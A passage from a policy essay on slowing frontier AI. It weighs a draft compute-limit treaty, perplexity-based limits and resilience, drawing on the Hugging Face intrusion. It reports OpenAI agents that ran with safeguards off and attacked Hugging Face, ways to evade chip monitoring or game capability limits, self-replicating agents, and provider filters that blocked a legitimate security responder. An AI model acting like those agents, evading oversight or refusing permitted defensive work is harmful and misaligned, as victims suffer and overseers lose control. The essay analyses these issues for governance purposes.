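| XI–XII | Violations | Sanctions and loss of chips, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |
| XIII–XV | Review and exit | Tests of new models inform the limits; a country leaving gives 12 months' notice and gives up its large chip clusters |

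The treaty limits computing power because nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-5 used about 66 times the permitted computing power and training Kimi K2.5 used about six times, so no one could legally repeat either run. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

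The chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed in low-precision arithmetic, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate they need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster of this size could train small models but would take a long time to train a banned one.

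Better training methods would undermine this calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²², or nine days on the same 16 chips. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers, so the treaty also restricts research. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery stays legal, although a more efficient training method invented for it could also help someone build a general model.

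To verify limits on AI research, governments would have to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. This might expose a large secret project, but a few people developing a new method on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

Under the draft treaty, inspecting a suspected site requires consensus on a council that at first has only two members, China and the United States. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and the treaty allows a country to use force without the council's prior approval. Enforcement between the two countries that matter most would therefore rest on much the same threat of sabotage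 that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so these precedents are a weak guide to what would follow a strike on a Chinese or American data centre.

The draft may also need tighter rules than it did in 2025. It mainly controls training, on the assumption that existing models could not do much to advance AI research by themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could substantially automate that research, governments would need more invasive controls on running models as well as training them.

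### Whether such a treaty could hold for software

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) studies past agreements to find out when arms control works. Countries have to want it, which depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against how horrific or destabilising it is. Arms control also has to be feasible, which requires clear rules, countries able to comply, a way to verify that others do, and only a few countries whose agreement is essential.

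The military value of superintelligence weakens the draft treaty's prospects. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but governments have banned only chemical weapons outright, because nuclear weapons are too useful to give up. Superintelligence could be even more useful. Scher and colleagues would answer that it is worthless if it kills its owner. The treaty therefore depends on leaders believing that superintelligence would probably do so, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025.

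The training limit is a number, so it is at least clear, but developers can satisfy a precise rule while defeating its purpose. Before the First World War, states banned projectiles that released poison gas, so Germany's first large chlorine attack, which used canisters instead, was technically legal. A limit on training could similarly push developers to improve models in other ways, such as by having them reason longer before answering.

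A government that can supervise its companies should be able to comply with the numerical limit. Accidents are still dangerous, because one side may retaliate for the other's mistake. Germany and Britain both held back from bombing cities early in the Second World War, until German bombers hit central London in error and Britain bombed Berlin in return.

Software is particularly hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a country could install different software as soon as the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre therefore suggest controlling large collections of chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. Such a system would still work despite some smuggling, because a violator needs many chips.

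The treaty's ability to withstand cheating depends on what inspectors can find. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to locate and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 hidden H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days, but would need about two years to match the estimated computation used to train GPT-5. A cheater could therefore break the rule quickly but could not easily overtake the most advanced models, as long as the research restrictions also held.

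Chip controls do much less about finished models, and the treaty would arrive too late for any dangerous model whose weights were already public.

The number of countries involved is more favourable, because the United States and China lead AI, just as two superpowers led much of Cold War arms control. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries agreed to pause but the pact was not enforced elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

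Together, these conditions favour a limit on very large training runs much more than a ban on research or a recall of software. The limit would weaken as methods improved.

### The petition for tools to slow down

Other campaigns have made less detailed demands or asked for a shorter delay. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. Its letter had more than 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

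The "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 28, 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It did not ask for a ban or an immediate pause. The petition argued that companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. It launched with 1,134 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and had 1,224 by the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

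The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but only a small minority of staff signed. A count from the launch, based on LinkedIn figures and quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

The signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for a coordinated slowdown. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether one would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder.

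Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the petition played down the danger. Its phrase "emerging risks" could mean agents that hack companies or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and worthwhile, because it let people with very different fears sign. A treaty or company rule, however, would have to define the phrase.

Some politicians want AI companies to act without waiting for the federal government. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to slow down together. They thought this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

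### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI made a more specific proposal on November 22, when Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, and a lower score means better predictions. Laboratories would not cross the first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a stated milestone.

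In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control.

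Perplexity has advantages over the treaty's measure. It reflects better training methods as well as more computing power, so a model cannot escape the limit just because it took little computing power to train. It also seems to track important capabilities. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss, the logarithm of perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which its models began solving open mathematical problems.

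But perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It does not reflect what the model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures on December 4 and listed this as the first of three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. The figures below compare OpenAI models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's capability index. They come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post.

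| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o1 and o3. A limit set just below 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change the score by adjusting its training mix or the format of the test. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning encouraged some of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, and a limit on loss would not have addressed it.

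The laboratories' scores are also not comparable, because each laboratory measures loss on its own private code. Outsiders can compare how fast the scores fall but cannot set one score as the limit for every laboratory. A common test would solve this only if no laboratory trained on it.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much a limit on perplexity might slow AI progress. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this holds for closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, since laboratories would put more effort into everything the limit does not cover.

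Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to collaborate on shared measures. The alternative to a single measure is to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would be harder to game, though the companies could disagree about each added measure. Kaplan also raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, whereas OpenAI's two essays name no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief. Outside checks probably matter more than the choice of measure, because a company could misreport any score it alone calculates.

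### Defection and China

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), every laboratory might be better off if all of them slowed down, but each gains an advantage by continuing while the others wait. Lamberth and Scharre cite a discouraging precedent from a study of 48 wars between states, in which one side's violation of the laws of war almost always led the other to violate them too.

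OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". So a company can slow down alone, at least briefly and after a scare. For a longer pause, companies would need a way to check that the others were keeping to it. The law might also have to change, since competition authorities could object to rivals agreeing to hold back their products. The pause would also have to include companies that have shown less interest. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing from the petition.

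A pause by American companies alone would probably be short-lived, because the best open Chinese models are only months behind. Supporters of pacing mostly accept this, and Ball argues that an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. China might welcome a limit that stopped American companies from pulling further ahead. For the same reason, Americans may see it as giving up their lead, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would do so. China would also have to let American inspectors into its data centres, and each country would suspect the other of hiding chips.

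### Concentrated power and the cost of delay

Limits also give power to whoever enforces them. The draft treaty would put AI chips under government supervision, track researchers and give two countries a veto over its main decisions. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in an earlier essay, *Governance of superintelligence*, that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

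Scher and colleagues reply that a race would be worse, because a successful one could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They would limit abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that a treaty concentrates power more than a race does, but it is less reassuring to people in countries without a seat on the council. Voluntary limits raise a smaller version of the problem, since the companies that write them could choose safety requirements that newcomers cannot afford.

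Advanced AI might cure diseases, so delaying it could mean that very many people die waiting for the cures. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would save 20 million lives a year in a world of 8 billion people. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 0.25 percentage points to save as many lives, on average, as it lost. A 20-year halt would have to lower it by five points. On these numbers, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could never justify the longer halt, while someone who puts it at 50% easily could. Counting future generations as well would strengthen the case for delay.

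The case for slowing down also depends on what people do with the time. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless but now believes six extra months might be decisive, because agents have made alignment researchers so much faster. Scher and colleagues are less confident that AI can solve its own alignment problem, which is one reason they want a much longer halt. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. A long halt also gives a secret project more time to catch up, and they expect leaders might one day have to choose between accepting that danger and ending the treaty.

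## The case for resilience over restriction

Limits on training, chips and model weights can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but they probably cannot prevent it for good. Some researchers argue that a capability gets cheaper once somebody has developed it, so many others will soon have it. They say controls strict enough to stop this would give governments great power over what people may build and publish. They think governments should put more effort into resilience instead, so that hospitals, utilities and software makers can withstand attacks by people who already have capable AI.

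### Falling costs and the adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, made this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), a reply to the nonproliferation part of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy. She agrees with them that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that society is not ready.

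Toner's objection is that training the best model gets more expensive over time, while matching any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Export controls can plausibly limit who trains the best models, since that takes an enormous cluster of chips. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help with a particular attack. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

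She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective at the same time.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that cost $100 million to train at first would cost about $11 million after two years, $1.2 million after four and $140,000 after six. But attackers rarely have to wait that long, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Stopping open releases everywhere might therefore delay attackers by years, but it would require control over every capable developer in the world, including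 those in China.

Toner calls the gap between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her examples for cybersecurity include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new AI capabilities into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

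There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is a limited delay, such as keeping a new model private for a while before anyone publishes an equivalent. The other is earlier warning, for example from trials that measure how much a model helps novices with a dangerous task.

Toner acknowledges that this might not work. The buffer could be too short, or a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. She writes that she would not much like our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years.

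### The power needed to enforce restrictions

Kapoor and Narayanan develop the argument about power in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object to "extraordinary" interventions, which tend to respond to harms that are expected but have not happened, burden companies and users who did not cause the harm, and bypass ordinary lawmaking, for instance through emergency declarations.

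Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip export controls modest, but they expect modest measures to fail and governments to respond with stricter ones. Keeping a capability scarce would require restricting open-weight models and paid access to closed ones, which would in turn require a licensing system that gives officials continuing authority over releases. They ask whether supporters of restriction would also require approval for every new model or limit where researchers may travel. They also expect the same questions to arise with later technologies, which would make the new powers permanent.

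One cited precedent is a 1995 US Senate bill written after the Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

The escalation argument is strong against trying to keep a capability scarce indefinitely, but much weaker against a delay of a few months with a fixed end date. Such a delay also answers Kapoor and Narayanan's question about where to draw the line. They accept that well-run evaluations before release could give defenders more time.

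Resilience also requires some intrusive powers. Disease monitoring can involve collecting health data, and DNA suppliers have to examine what their customers buy to screen orders. These measures seem easier to limit than control over AI research because they apply to a few specific activities, but a government could still abuse them.

### Slow institutions

In November 2026 the same two researchers and Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They chart views of AI by how seriously each takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously it takes the obstacles that slow this down, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. They think too few people take both seriously.

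Kapoor and colleagues also think that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that a powerful enough AI would overcome the obstacles. This assumption leads the critics to concentrate on slowing the technology. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available and call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences.

But slow institutions are also a problem for resilience. If organisations take years to adopt new technology, hospitals and power companies will be slow to adopt new defences. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their Knight essay that attackers do not have to go through the same slow process. They also say governments have neglected resilience because legislatures have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of local organisations have to act, whereas a president acting alone can restrict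 a few AI companies. These obstacles explain the neglect well, but they are also a reason to doubt that governments will do much better in the next few years.

### Hugging Face's defence

The attack on Hugging Face in July tested both policies, because the company had to respond to capable agents while developers restricted the models it wanted to use. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models that sort its security data helped flag the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the attack's timeline, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

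Hugging Face first tried frontier models hosted by other companies, which Fortune (2026) reports were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and sent no stolen credentials outside the company. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Hugging Face needed the model to detect the intrusion, but the company's own account mentions it only for the analysis.

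The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that restrictions can hurt defenders when they most need help. OpenAI's agents were running with their safeguards off, while Hugging Face could not get past its suppliers' safeguards. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

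Hugging Face's experience is weaker evidence against restriction in general. The obstacle was a filter, which a developer could relax for verified security teams without publishing any weights, as OpenAI does through its trusted-access programme. Hugging Face writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The open model also made the investigation faster but did not prevent the break-in. Faster alerting, a simpler change, might have helped more. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

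Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an incident. That is easier for an AI company with its own chips and engineers than for a school or a small hospital.

On July 25 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). The computing power would go to Hugging Face's community of developers, so the request was closer to a contribution to public defence than to damages. OpenAI had not agreed by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

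That same day, dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which will develop open-source AI tools for defence. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, so it has a commercial interest in this approach.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

More computing power would help defenders find flaws in software. Repairing them is another matter, and the data on repair are discouraging.

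In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software for flaws and keeps a public ledger of what they find. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has tracked the ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and later in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The November figure for flaws reported to maintainers, the people who look after each project, comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), which covers Garrity's second review.

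| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In about two months, the number of reported flaws awaiting a fix grew by 2,770, while the number marked fixed grew by 15. By November, only about 4% of the flaws in these two groups had a recorded fix.

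The state of repairs is probably somewhat better than the ledger indicates. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that the ledger covers only Anthropic's reports to open-source projects. It omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. Anthropic also updates the ledger irregularly, with no update between late May and early September, so some projects may have fixed flaws that the ledger still lists as open.

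Still, human work slows the process at several points. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. By October Anthropic had over 29,000 candidate flaws, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. After review, a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to write a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

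Anthropic's new service offers free, regular scans to projects that sign up. VulnCheck objects that this leaves maintainers to check the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. A project that receives many doubtful reports may take longer to reach the serious ones.

Defenders do not have to fix every software flaw. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Defenders would have a far more manageable task if they could predict which flaws attackers would use.

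That low number is only partly reassuring, because it covers only flaws credited to Anthropic and probably reflects how much work it has taken to turn a flaw into a working attack. Agents are getting better at that work. On ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking, Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120, while most other models tested solved fewer than 15. Once many people have models as capable as those two, attackers may exploit a larger share of known flaws.

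Agents are also adding to the backlog of unfixed security flaws. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI agents connect to other systems. Developers had fixed the five flaws that the researchers identified publicly, but many of those reported privately were still unfixed.

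### Harm that nobody can undo

Resilience works best when the damage can be repaired. A company can restore deleted files from a backup and replace stolen passwords, but nobody can bring back the people killed in an epidemic. If good preparation halved the deaths from an engineered disease that would otherwise kill ten million people, five million would still die.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a related objection in July. Perrigo reports that Amodei said he had never supported a ban on open-weight models, but was terrified of cyber and biological attacks in which the attacker has a structural advantage. He wants governments to test every model above a certain capability level, open or closed, before its release. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major terrorist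 attack using AI as a credible concern.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attacker needs more than information. The attacker must also obtain materials and equipment and have practical laboratory skills, and governments can intervene at each of these steps. This is a good reason to screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials, but those are also restrictions, applied to laboratory supplies instead of AI models. Even *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall and McQuade's (2026) plan for biosecurity, begins with prevention, including DNA screening and rules for biological AI tools, before turning to detection, response and resilience.

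### Agents acting on their own

The case for resilience mostly assumes that the threat is people misusing AI. Toner explicitly excludes from her case the danger that AI systems escape human control. She argues that societies have long experience adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but no experience dealing with machines more capable than people.

Fixing a server's vulnerabilities makes it harder for both criminals and unsupervised agents to break in. Hugging Face, for example, began defending itself without knowing who or what was behind the attack. Better-defended servers would also give self-replicating agents fewer places to run.

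These defences offer much less protection against an agent inside its developer's own systems, where it may have legitimate access and could influence later models. Some forms of restriction suit this problem better. Toner finds export controls more promising for limiting who can train the most capable models than for keeping weaker ones away from terrorists.

### Combining the two

The two policies can work together, because organisations need time to prepare and restriction can provide it. If attackers get a capability *B* months after defenders do, and an organisation needs *D* months to prepare, then it is exposed for *D* − *B* months whenever *D* is larger than *B*. The public had a model nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview within about five months, so an organisation that needed a year to prepare would have been exposed for about seven months. Delaying public access by another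 three months would cut this to about four months, as would preparing three months faster. Doing both would cut it to about one. If an organisation never prepares, a delay only postpones its exposure.

This suggests tying restrictions to repairs. A developer that gives a powerful model to selected defenders first could publish how many serious flaws those defenders have fixed, and use that number to help decide when to widen access. If the number barely rises, as in Anthropic's ledger, the delay is being wasted, and funding maintainers would probably do more good than extending it.

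Support for defenders also needs to reach organisations that cannot protect themselves. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic reorganised its programmes for defenders into three tiers of access in October. But access does little for a clinic with no security staff. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to societal resilience. That is 250 times what Delangue requested. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the foundation says it expects to direct significant resources to organisations that are important to society but cannot spend heavily on cybersecurity.

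OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, also combines the two approaches. It describes the present as a "defender's window" and asks governments to require AI developers, the companies that host and deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also calls for slowing development when safety falls behind.

The right mix of restriction and resilience depends on the harm. For most software flaws, a short delay and fast repairs seem better than a long restriction, since attackers will get similar models anyway and people can usually recover. For a model that could help someone start a pandemic, a longer delay is easier to justify, because vaccines and monitoring systems take longer to build and one failure could kill millions.
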